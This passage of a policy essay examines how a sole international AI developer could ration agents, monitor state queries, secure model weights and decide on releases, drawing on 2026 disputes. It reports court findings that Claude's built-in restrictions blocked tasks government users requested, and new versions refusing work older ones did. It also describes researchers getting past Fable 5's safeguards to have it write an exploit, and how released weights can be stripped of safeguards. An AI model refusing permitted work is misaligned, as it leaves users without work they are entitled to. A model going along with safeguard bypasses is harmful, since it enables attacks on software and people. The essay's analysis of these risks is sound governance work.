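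A daily quota does not prevent such a burst. The small state could run 1.4 million agents at once if it used its chip-hours for the day in a single hour and the developer had enough free chips. The treaty therefore needs a separate limit on *concurrent agents*, meaning copies of the model working at the same time. The limit has to count sub-agents too, since one agent can start many more.

This limit should be a fixed number that rises only when the members agree to raise it. Percentages suit the sharing of benefits because they rise with capacity, but a limit on danger shouldn't rise automatically. If capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, a percentage would let the small state's 59,000 agents become more than 1.2 million in two years without anyone deciding that this was safe. The members should also review the limit with each new model, because a more capable agent can do more damage.

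An agent limit is crude, because a country digitising ten million land deeds may need as many agents as one planning a cyberattack. But a country that needs more agents can ask for a temporary increase and explain why. The limit's great advantage is that the developer can enforce it without reading anything, because its own software starts every agent and can count them.

Other limits are much more intrusive:

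| Limit | What somebody has to inspect | How a state might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent agents | The number of agents | Borrow a friendly state's quota |
| AI research | Code and experiments | Split the project into ordinary programming tasks |
| Mass surveillance | The data and the reason for analysing it | Describe it as tax or health administration |
| Autonomous weapons | Where the model's output goes | Let the model choose targets and another system fire |

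The ban on other developers needs some limit on AI research. Without one, a state could use the shared model to find ways of training a dangerous system with less computing power, perhaps little enough to stay below the legal limit. Under a related rule in Forethought's draft treaty, a member that gets permission for a large training run must let inspectors verify that the new model won't be able to automate much AI research.

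Heavy use might reveal a secret AI programme. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month. A state seriously trying to catch up would probably also need a great many agents for a long time, but so would a state rewriting its pension system. Heavy use is therefore a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that a state has a secret programme. A total ban on help with machine learning would stop a university from building a small model to spot crop disease.

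### Letting states keep their queries secret

Governments have good reasons to hide what they ask the models. Their requests could include patients' records, the lowest price they will accept in a trade deal, or a list of weaknesses in their own defences. The developer's staff would come from many countries, and some might report to their home countries' intelligence services.

Monitoring doesn't require the supplier to read the queries. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes an example in Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security users. A safeguard gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores. This protects the customer's secrets very well, but it leaves the supplier with no way of knowing whether the customer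 is keeping its promises.

A sole developer could use a similar filter and send the scores to a small group of inspectors from several countries. The inspectors would see only that a state had, say, forty high scores for AI research in a week. If the pattern continued, they could ask the state to explain it, and then ask to see the requests. A state that refused would at least have to do so openly. The filter should still automatically block the worst requests, such as those for help with pathogens.

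Some governments would reject even this for their most sensitive work. The treaty could allow each state a much smaller confidential portion, perhaps 2,000 agents, that inspectors never examine. This should again be a fixed number, because if every state could keep 10% of its quota confidential, the state of 1.45 billion people would have up to 148,000 unwatched agents. With 2,000, a foreign ministry could prepare for negotiations in private, but a state would struggle to watch a whole population. A state could still do a lot of harm with 2,000 very capable agents, so the confidential portion should exclude the functions that the developer reserves for vetted users.

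Surveillance and military use are harder to limit than AI research, partly because members disagree about what to forbid. Almost every state wants help defending its networks, and in many states the armed forces do that work. A ban on all military use would either deny those states this help or push them to disguise the military use. Members would more easily agree on a narrower ban on letting the model select and attack people without human approval, though inspectors would have trouble checking compliance from the requests alone.

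### The Pentagon's objection to a supplier's influence

Hiding a government's usage from the developer may not be enough to satisfy that government. In 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a *supply-chain risk*, a label that shuts a company out of military systems, even though Anthropic couldn't see how the military used its models.

Anthropic's terms allowed a wide range of military and intelligence work but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused on 26 February (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026), and Hegseth announced the designation the next day. The Pentagon gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

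The Pentagon argued that it couldn't rely on a supplier that might interfere. A memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable its model or change the model's behaviour during a military operation. Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Michael, Anthropic said in negotiations that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its restrictions. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes a fear that Anthropic might cut off its model because of its ideological views.

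Anthropic replied that once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a model, the company can't access, change or shut it down. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they reflected what the models could do reliably, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), the company's lawyer told the appeals judges that a government can decline to buy a model it doesn't like.

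Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts have disagreed about them. On 27 August, the California court struck down the designation made under a law on sabotage by an "adversary". It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had retreated from its claim about secret access to the model. The court also thought the government had not behaved as if it really feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a different law to compel Anthropic to supply its models, and agencies later discussed using Mythos.

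On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, and the majority decided that motives don't matter. It accepted that Anthropic meant well, but Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. The judges also noted several occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked tasks requested by government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). One such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and the California court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved it.

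The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, holding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also reports. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and subversion, not a company that openly states its restrictions and sticks to them. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

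The appeals ruling stands for now, but on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

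Anthropic has the stronger argument about a sudden shutdown, because the government produced no evidence that the company could cause one. The majority's point about new versions is harder to dismiss. Whoever trains the next model decides much of what it will refuse, and a customer may discover a change only when it needs a task that the model now refuses. A sole developer would have this influence over every member state at once. If it ran the model on its own computers, as it normally would, it could also cut off a state or change the filters overnight.

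The Pentagon and Anthropic could at least part company. Hegseth told Anthropic that the military had many other suppliers to choose from. A member of a sole developer would have none, so the rules have to give it some of the protection that a second supplier would:

- Each state can keep using a version that it has tested for a fixed period, perhaps a year, after a new one comes out. The developer can still repair security holes in the old version.
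- The developer publishes a list of the tasks that a new version refuses and the old one performed, and states can test the new version before they switch.
- The treaty itself lists the forbidden uses, and they are the same for every member. The developer's staff can't add to the list or grant private exceptions by telephone.

Keeping an old version in use for a year also prolongs exposure to its undiscovered dangers, so the developer would need the power to retire it early if it proved unsafe. That power would raise the Pentagon's complaint again. One compromise is to let the developer suspend the dangerous function immediately, but require it to get the members' approval within days to withdraw the whole version.

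The common list of forbidden uses would be difficult to negotiate. The appeals court held that in the United States the president and the defense secretary must balance the risks of military AI, and many governments would take the same view of their own leaders. Some governments would rather not join than let other countries decide what their armed forces may do. States are more likely to agree on a short list, particularly if it leaves out promises that nobody could check inside a state's confidential portion.

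## Deciding whether anyone ever receives the weights

A state that worries about its supplier's influence could ask for the model's weights. With those and enough chips, it could run the model without anyone else seeing its requests, remove the safeguards for a few hundred dollars, and give copies to its allies. The limit on concurrent agents would no longer work, because the developer can only count agents that its own software starts. The state might also weaken the model's safety training by accident. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that well-meaning users can do this when they fine-tune a model, and that standard tests often miss the change.

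A developer that withholds the weights this year can still hand them over next year, but one that hands them over can't change its mind. Suppose b is what the recipients would gain next year from having the weights instead of ordinary access, p is the chance that the year will show the release to be a mistake, and H is the harm that the mistake would do. Waiting a year is better when

p × H > b

If H is $1 trillion and b is $10 billion, the developer should wait whenever p is above 1%. For most users b is modest, because they can already query the model.

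### Where China proposes to draw the line

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites or apps. According to the ministry's answers in Yicai's *Overseas Local Deployment of Restricted AI Technology Falls Under Export Control* (2026, in Chinese), the controls would apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. A bank in Jakarta could therefore query a restricted Chinese model through an API, but the developer would need a licence to install it on the bank's servers.

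There are some steps in between. A Chinese company that put a restricted model on its cloud servers abroad could get an automatic licence, because the ministry considers the risk fairly controllable. Lightweight models that run on a user's device would be exempt, even though the user would have the weights. At the other extreme, Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports a proposed ban on exporting the core technology of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data.

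The proposed controls are surprisingly gentle on open release. The ministry says in its fuller statement, carried in Phoenix's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Export Catalogue* (2026, in Chinese), that open-sourcing would also qualify for automatic licences and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Six days after the proposal, a state media account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

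This order is reasonable for a country that wants foreigners to adopt its models. It would be wrong for a sole developer, because a copy on one known bank's servers is easier to track than a file anyone can download.

### Why states would still ask

Some governments want their own copy of the weights so they can be independent of the developer. With a copy, Peru could fine-tune the model on Quechua court records without asking anyone, and its army could do the same with secret manuals. Peru would still depend on the developer for the next version and on suppliers for chips.

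Network delay matters for a few uses. A request from New Zealand to a data centre in Europe takes roughly a third of a second to get there and back, which is too slow for steering a robot but hardly noticeable when drafting a letter. The developer could fix this by running a data centre nearby.

Secrecy is harder to provide when users have only remote access to a model. Even if inspectors see only risk scores, a foreign ministry may not want anyone to know how heavily it used its model on the night before a negotiation.

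The hardest wish to meet is insurance against a cut-off. In June 2026, Anthropic's foreign customers lost two models within hours because of an American order, and a state with its own copy of the weights would have kept using them. But the developer also couldn't revoke that state's access, however badly it behaved. Engineers can adjust how long a state keeps its access after a dispute begins, but they can't fully satisfy both the state and the developer.

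| Option | Independence | Speed | Secrecy | Insurance against a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | None | Good, with regional data centres | Partial | None |
| Weights encrypted and split among members | Only for a group acting together | Unchanged | Unchanged | Only for a group large enough to unlock them |
| In-country hosting | Little | Good | Fairly good | Until the permission to run expires |
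| Transfer to a licensed national body | Considerable | Good | Good, except from inspectors | Good |
| Open release | Full, but with an older or narrower model | Good | Full | Full, but with an older or narrower model |

### Keeping the weights at home

A developer that never releases its weights may still lose them to a thief. The usual scale for measuring protection comes from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, who defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND:

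| Level | Whom the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders |
| SL4 | The leading state agencies, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same agencies, when the target is a top priority |

A sole developer would need SL5, because its best model would be better than anyone else's and every large intelligence agency would want a copy. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker at this level as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the help of a state.

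AI companies are well short of that, though outsiders can only estimate how far. In 2024, Belfield wrote that no company met SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. AI Lab Watch, a blog about the companies' safety practices, said OpenAI's plans sounded like SL2 or slightly better. In 2026, the commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* argued that recent blunders at Anthropic showed a low standard of basic security. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states more firmly that current best practice doesn't reach SL5.

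Competition explains some of the delay. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind as recommending SL2 for models that could help considerably with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that automate AI research. DeepMind adds that the whole field would have to adopt SL4 together, presumably because a company that adopted it alone would fall behind its competitors. A sole developer would have no competitors, so it couldn't justify a delay this way.

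Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Under their draft standard, a company would keep the weights in *weight enclaves*, groups of machines that run only tested and signed code. Each enclave would be in a single building, on a network with no outside connection. The link out of the enclave would be slow, so that the weights couldn't leave quickly even if every other defence failed.

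A rough calculation shows how the slow link would help. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 10^12 bytes. If the link carried a million bytes a second, a thief would need

10^12 / 10^6 = 10^6 seconds

or nearly 12 days, which gives the guards a reasonable chance of noticing.

The same defence wouldn't work for a public service, because a link slow enough to keep the weights from leaving would be too slow to carry the model's answers. By Epoch AI's estimates for typical coding tasks, a site with 10,000 Blackwell chips might produce about 18 million tokens a second, or some 70 million bytes of text. Every four hours, the site would send out as much data as the weights contain.

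The draft covers training and internal use, and a company can't serve the public from a network with no outside connection. The developer could keep its newest model at SL5, but it would have to serve customers from somewhere less secure. This is a good reason to delay offering a new model, even through an API, until its theft would be less disastrous.

An international body would also have trouble with staff. Belfield notes that many secure government facilities employ only citizens, sometimes only those born in the country, and that people may have to work in hot, windowless rooms without their phones. A developer with staff from a hundred countries couldn't use the citizenship rule, so it would need stricter checks on what each person can do alone. The draft standard would require two people to approve critical operations on the weights, which helps against a single spy but not against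 two from the same agency.

Protecting the weights doesn't protect the research behind them. RAND observes in a separate report that a company can gather its weights on a few guarded servers, but its research insights are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation. A state that learned the developer's methods would still need a great many chips to use them, so the ban on large training runs remains important even if the weights are safe.

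### Splitting the key among members

Locking up the weights doesn't protect other members from the country where they are kept. Forethought therefore proposes, if technically feasible, encrypting the weights and distributing parts among the nine founding members of its Intelsat for AGI. Six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. This is meant to stop the United States, which would host half the project's computing capacity, from seizing the data centres and keeping the model for itself.

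One way to do this is to split the key that unlocks the weights. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. Japan, Canada and Germany each get a point on the line y = 7 + 3x: (1, 10) for Japan, (2, 13) for Canada and (3, 16) for Germany. Any two countries can draw the line through their points, follow it back to x = 0 and read off the 7. One country alone can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Requiring six countries takes a more complicated curve, one that takes six points to determine. Adi Shamir published this method in 1979 and cryptographers trust it, so the mathematics is the most mature part of the plan.

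The politics are less tidy, because Forethought uses one rule for decrypting the weights and another for deciding to release them:

| Action | Who can do it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypt the weights | Any six founders | Any four founders |
| Vote to release them, in the main proposal | Two-thirds of the votes, plus six founders | The United States alone, or any four founders |
| Vote to release them, in the draft treaty | Two-thirds of the votes | The United States alone |

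With 52% of the votes, the United States can veto a release, but it can't stop the other founders from decrypting a model. Any six founders can combine their parts of the key to unlock one, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six don't include the United States. If six of its allies voted to release a model and lost, they could still unlock it.

Under the draft treaty, a release could also be approved and then blocked. If countries outside the founding group bought the remaining 23% of the shares, they and the United States would have 75% of the votes and could approve a release without any other founder. Although the United States has the final say on whether a release is lawful, any four of the other founders could still prevent it by refusing to supply their parts of the key.

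There is a case for letting six founders act without the United States. If it seized the data centres, the others could restart the model from a backup elsewhere. But the same power would let them ignore a vote they had lost. In normal times, the treaty could require an additional key, which an independent official would hand over only after a valid vote. This requirement would lapse if a member seized the developer's machines.

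The nine founders are also not fully independent of one another. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and would need just one more partner to unlock the model. A broader group of key-holders would make this harder but would also slow an emergency decryption.

A more basic weakness is that a split key protects the weights only while they are stored. A chip needs the weights in readable form to answer a question, so somebody has to unlock them before the service can start. After that, whoever controls the machines may be able to copy them. The scheme would therefore fail in an American seizure, the case it is meant for, unless the chips could hide the weights from the people in the building.

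Another approach, *model splitting*, gives each party a different portion of the weights and has it do only its own part of each calculation, so the whole model is never in one place. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) found relatively little research on using model splitting for shared control. One open question is how much computing a party would need to recreate the missing portions. If nine founders held equal portions, eight of them might well be able to combine theirs and retrain the ninth.

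It would also be slow. If the work had to pass through nine countries for each token, with a tenth of a second for each step, a 500-token answer would take

500 × 9 × 0.1 = 450 seconds

or seven and a half minutes. Few people would wait that long to have a letter translated.

Computation on encrypted data could keep the weights hidden even while the model runs. In *secure multi-party computation*, the developer splits each weight into random-looking pieces, so that a weight of 12 might become 5 in Canada and 7 in Japan. The two countries calculate with their pieces and combine only the final result. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer work on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer, which the key-holders decrypt.

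Reuel and colleagues, citing studies from 2019 to 2023, report that even the best methods of this kind made AI models about 100 times slower. At that rate, the small state whose quota supported 59,000 coding agents would get about 590. The methods may have improved since, but even a tenfold slowdown would be a serious loss when chips are scarce. They may still be worthwhile for rare, sensitive jobs, such as an inspector's test of a model that no single country is allowed to hold.

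### Sealed machines in a member state

In-country hosting relies on special hardware. The factory builds a secret identity into each chip, which the chip uses to prove to the developer which chip it is and which program it is running. If both are acceptable, the developer sends the weights, encrypted so that only this chip can decrypt them. The chip decrypts them in a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment*, and sends out the model's answers but not the weights. The host country can switch the machine off, but it shouldn't be able to read what is in the protected area.

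This has to withstand a very determined attacker, the host government. Even SL5 normally depends on the defender controlling the building, but the host government may employ the guards, and could take a machine to a laboratory and work on it for years.

Current chips aren't designed for that. Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial AI chips don't try to guard against physical attacks. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also depend on a separate processor in the host machine to protect their memory and check their code. No current design prevents someone from combining several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone. Reuel and colleagues add that independent experts had hardly tested these protections on AI chips, and had found many weaknesses in similar protections on ordinary processors.

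A casing that detects tampering would help. In one design, an electric current runs through the casing, and the chip erases its secrets if the current is broken. But AI chips run hot and exchange a lot of data, so cooling and cables have to pass through the casing, and every opening is a possible way in. Reuel and colleagues found little evidence of how well such casings work in practice. Chip makers need years to develop new security features, so a developer that wanted to offer in-country hosting would have to involve them long before the first machine arrived.

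The number of sites matters as well. Suppose each has a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. With one site in each of 100 member states, the chance of at least one loss is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

With ten regional sites, the chance of a leak is about 10%. A single leak is enough to permanently lose control of the weights, so a few shared sites are much safer than one for every member. The host of a regional site would gain some power over its neighbours, but the developer could reduce this by letting each country use two sites.

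The developer could keep some ability to revoke access by requiring the machines to renew their authorization every month. If the developer refused a renewal, the host state would have up to a month of service left before the machines erased the weights. A longer period would better protect the state against a sudden loss of access, but would also give it longer to misuse the model.

Until the hardware improves, it would be safest to assume that a host government can eventually extract any weights on its territory. The developer should send a model only if it could tolerate that government having a copy. The sealed machines would still be useful, because they would slow the government down and stop ordinary thieves.

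### Transfer to licensed national bodies

Belfield's second route gives the weights to a licensed company or public agency, which can fine-tune the model as well as run it. The transfer is fairly simple, because a model with a trillion weights fits on a drive the size of a wallet. Under the draft SL5 standard, large files would move between enclaves on encrypted drives. A developer could send the weights the same way and the key separately.

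Keeping the model safe after it arrives is much harder. Every licence-holder would need to be as secure as the developer, because a thief can target the least secure one. If the richest AI companies have struggled to get past SL3, a small country's digital agency is unlikely to reach SL5. The agency's own government is also a risk, since a ministry that can license the agency can probably order it to hand over the weights.

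Belfield's inspectors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, who can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Dangerous fine-tuning may also take only minutes and a handful of examples, so an inspector who visits once a month would probably miss it.

Inspectors could do better if they monitored the machines continuously and approved every program before it ran. But the licensed body would then have little more freedom than a country with sealed machines, and its independence was the main reason for giving it the weights. A country that needs a model that understands its laws and languages can get one by fine-tuning on the developer's computers. For the most capable models, a licensed transfer seems to add a lot of risk for a fairly small benefit. A transfer is easier to defend for an older model that the developer may soon release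 to everyone anyway.

### Opening older and narrow models

In a paper written in July 2025 and posted in February 2026, Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release open-weight models in tiers, according to how safe they can show the models to be. Most models could remain open to anyone. If a model exceeded an agreed danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, under security rules like those of UK Biobank, which shares health data with approved scientists. Others could experiment in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where they can use a model without getting its weights.

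AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would help set the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may become too capable for any of the open tiers.

Their main complaint about the present system is that each company sets its own standard. In 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might give significant help with chemical or biological weapons, and kept its weights private. DeepSeek's R1 model, which anyone could download, had done better than Opus 4 on combined tests of general ability. The tests didn't cover weapons knowledge, so they don't prove R1 was equally dangerous, but Anthropic's caution achieved less than it would have if every developer had been as careful.

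A sole developer could apply one standard to every decision about releasing weights. It would also lose the most common defence of open release, that people can already get the same ability elsewhere. When several companies compete, a developer can argue that if it doesn't release a model, a rival will release a similar one within months, so its own release adds only a few months of risk. Under a sole developer, nobody else may train such a model, so a release would be the cause of all the harm that followed for as long as the ban lasted.

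The defence may return as a model ages. Training methods improve, so firms need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability. Suppose a model took C operations to train, the legal limit is L, and the computation needed for the same ability falls by a factor of g each year. Firms could legally match the model after

ln(C / L) / ln(g) years

If a model needed 10^28 operations and g is 3, firms could match it after about two years under Forethought's limit of 10^27, and after more than eight years under the limit of 10^24 that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for MAGIC. But Hausenloy and colleagues also want to lower the limit as methods improve. If the limit fell as fast as the methods improved, nobody could ever legally match the old model, and its age alone would never justify a release.

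An old model could also help people break the ban. Someone with its weights could continue training where the developer stopped, and perhaps get close to the frontier with a training run that was legal on its own. To prevent this, the treaty should count the computation used to train the original model towards the limit for any model built from it. Inspectors would still have to find the people training these models, which would be difficult once thousands of copies of the weights were in circulation.

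Before the developer releases a model's weights, evaluators should remove its safeguards and deliberately fine-tune it for harm, since some recipients will do both. They should also allow for recipients having better tools later, because the developer can't tighten the rules after release. Özcan and colleagues describe several ways to make safeguards harder to remove, including *machine unlearning*, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge. All are at an early stage, and it isn't clear that the knowledge stays erased when someone retrains the model.

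The tier for verified researchers needs particular caution, because Meta's LLaMA leaked after a similar release. Licences are also weak protection. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licences prohibited. If a leak would be catastrophic, a white-box session in the developer's secure room is a better way to let outside scientists study the model.

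Narrow models are the easiest to release, provided evaluators check that the skill isn't itself dangerous, as a skill with viruses could be. A program that recognises spoken Bemba can't plan a cyberattack. If it fits on a phone, a nurse could use it without a quota in a clinic with no internet connection, and nobody could cut off access.

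## Enforcing the limits and keeping access dependable

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

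On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. There were more than 100 of them, according to a Reuters source cited in Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The letter was a response to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix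 the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order after he refused.

Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that if every company had to recall a model over such a finding, nobody could release a new one. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

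Later tests mostly supported Anthropic on the technical point. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and officials didn't have the results on the night of 12 June. Within about two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the method more than 99% of the time, so the government's original request for a fix seems to have been feasible, though the filter wrongly flags ordinary programming work more often.

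Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government lifted its controls on the models but that Lutnick could reimpose them if Anthropic fell short of its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for future models and report malicious activity.

### Limits that a login can check

If a developer can't check whether a limit applies to someone when they sign in, it can only enforce the limit by shutting out everyone. Anthropic couldn't check nationality this way, but it could easily have suspended a single company, because each business account already belongs to a known organisation.

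The partial return on 26 June used this simpler kind of limit. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, so Anthropic needed to know only which organisation an account belonged to. A US rule of November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips also doesn't depend on individuals' nationality. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies to data centres that provide significant computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. A supplier can usually look up where a company is headquartered, though a chain of shell companies may hide its parent.

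Each common check establishes something different:

| Check | What it can establish | What it misses | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number or email | Somebody controls that number or address | Who they are | Low |
| Internet address | Roughly where the connection comes from | Users who route their traffic through another country | Moderate, since it reveals people's movements |
| Passport and live selfie | Name, age and one nationality | A second nationality, and who uses the account afterwards | High, since a thief could steal the documents |
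| Company register | The firm exists and where it is registered | Hidden owners, and what its staff do | Low, because the record is public |
| Physical security key | The registered key is present | Whether its owner is passing on requests for others | Low |

Even a good nationality check would make many mistakes on a large service. Suppose a developer has 200 million users, 1% of whom are nationals of a state it must exclude. The check catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of everybody else:

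nationals correctly blocked = 2 million × 0.95 = 1.9 million

others wrongly blocked = 198 million × 0.01 = 1.98 million

More than half of the people who lost access would be cut off by mistake. Many of them would probably be refugees, people with two passports, or people without a passport.

Collecting citizenship data also makes it easier to exclude people by nationality. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown so that it may collect this data. American customers lost the models in June along with everyone else, and American companies were among the loudest critics. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban. Without that pressure, an order that affected only foreigners might well have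 lasted longer.

A sole developer could tie each business or government account to the member state whose quota it uses, so that it wouldn't need to ask for users' citizenship. A Kenyan nurse at a hospital in Oslo would then use Norway's quota, and a dispute with Kenya wouldn't affect her work. If the developer had to suspend a state, it would already have a list of the accounts concerned.

The separate body that vouches for public users could confirm a fact about a person, such as whether they are over 18, by issuing a signed digital certificate containing only the answer. But the certificate is only as reliable as the documents behind it, and a government can issue genuine passports in false names to its spies. The developer would therefore still need to investigate applicants itself before giving them access to the most dangerous functions.

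### How access leaks between tiers

A sign-in check applies only to the person who signs in. A vetted engineer might lend her login to a friend, or a dishonest firm might build a website that forwards strangers' requests through its own account, which would look to the developer like a single paying customer. Since Mythos costs no more than Fable, a reseller could buy access at the normal rate and charge extra for a model without Fable's safeguards.

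Users can also evade bans on whole countries. Nolan cites a Semafor report that US officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used Amazon's method on Fable 5, although Anthropic prohibits use from inside China. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with it.

Physical security keys prevent people from sharing a password, but an account's owner can still sign in and run a program that relays other people's requests. Rate limits don't stop sharing either, because ten people who each send 20 requests a day stay within one person's limit of 200.

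The developer could look for accounts that are busy at all hours, in several languages and on unrelated subjects. A large hospital's account would also fit this description, so the developer should compare each account's use with the work its owner described, and ask for an explanation before restricting anything. Honest users lose some privacy under such monitoring, since software has to examine what they ask.

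Test purchases would be less intrusive, because nobody would have to read other customers' requests. The developer's investigators could buy access from a reseller, send a request that contains a unique phrase, and search the logs for that phrase to identify the account leaking access. They could repeat this every week for as long as resellers advertised. Test purchases wouldn't detect private arrangements between friends.

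A state that has lost access might also borrow a friendly government's account. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has a similar worry about chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the November rule aims to stop customers from getting round restrictions through data centres in third countries. A sole developer could require the final user to be named for every leased share of capacity, but it couldn't stop an ally from asking the questions itself and passing on the answers. Revocation therefore slows and reduces misuse without ending it. It would greatly hinder an operation that needs thousands of agents, but would do very little if the operation needs only a single answer.

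### What customers and governments concluded

Legion, a legal technology company in San Jose with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June, asking the court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). According to TechSpot, the company said that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive. It also argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal powers. This argument had some basis, since Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access.

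Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no court settled the question. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, says in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The controls lasted 18 days, too short for most lawsuits but long enough to badly hurt a small company. An appeal against a sole developer would therefore have to produce a decision in days.

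US allies worried instead about their access to American models. Delegates at the G7 summit in France discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies (Reuters, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). French President Emmanuel Macron argued that wider access was in Washington's interest because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, 2026).

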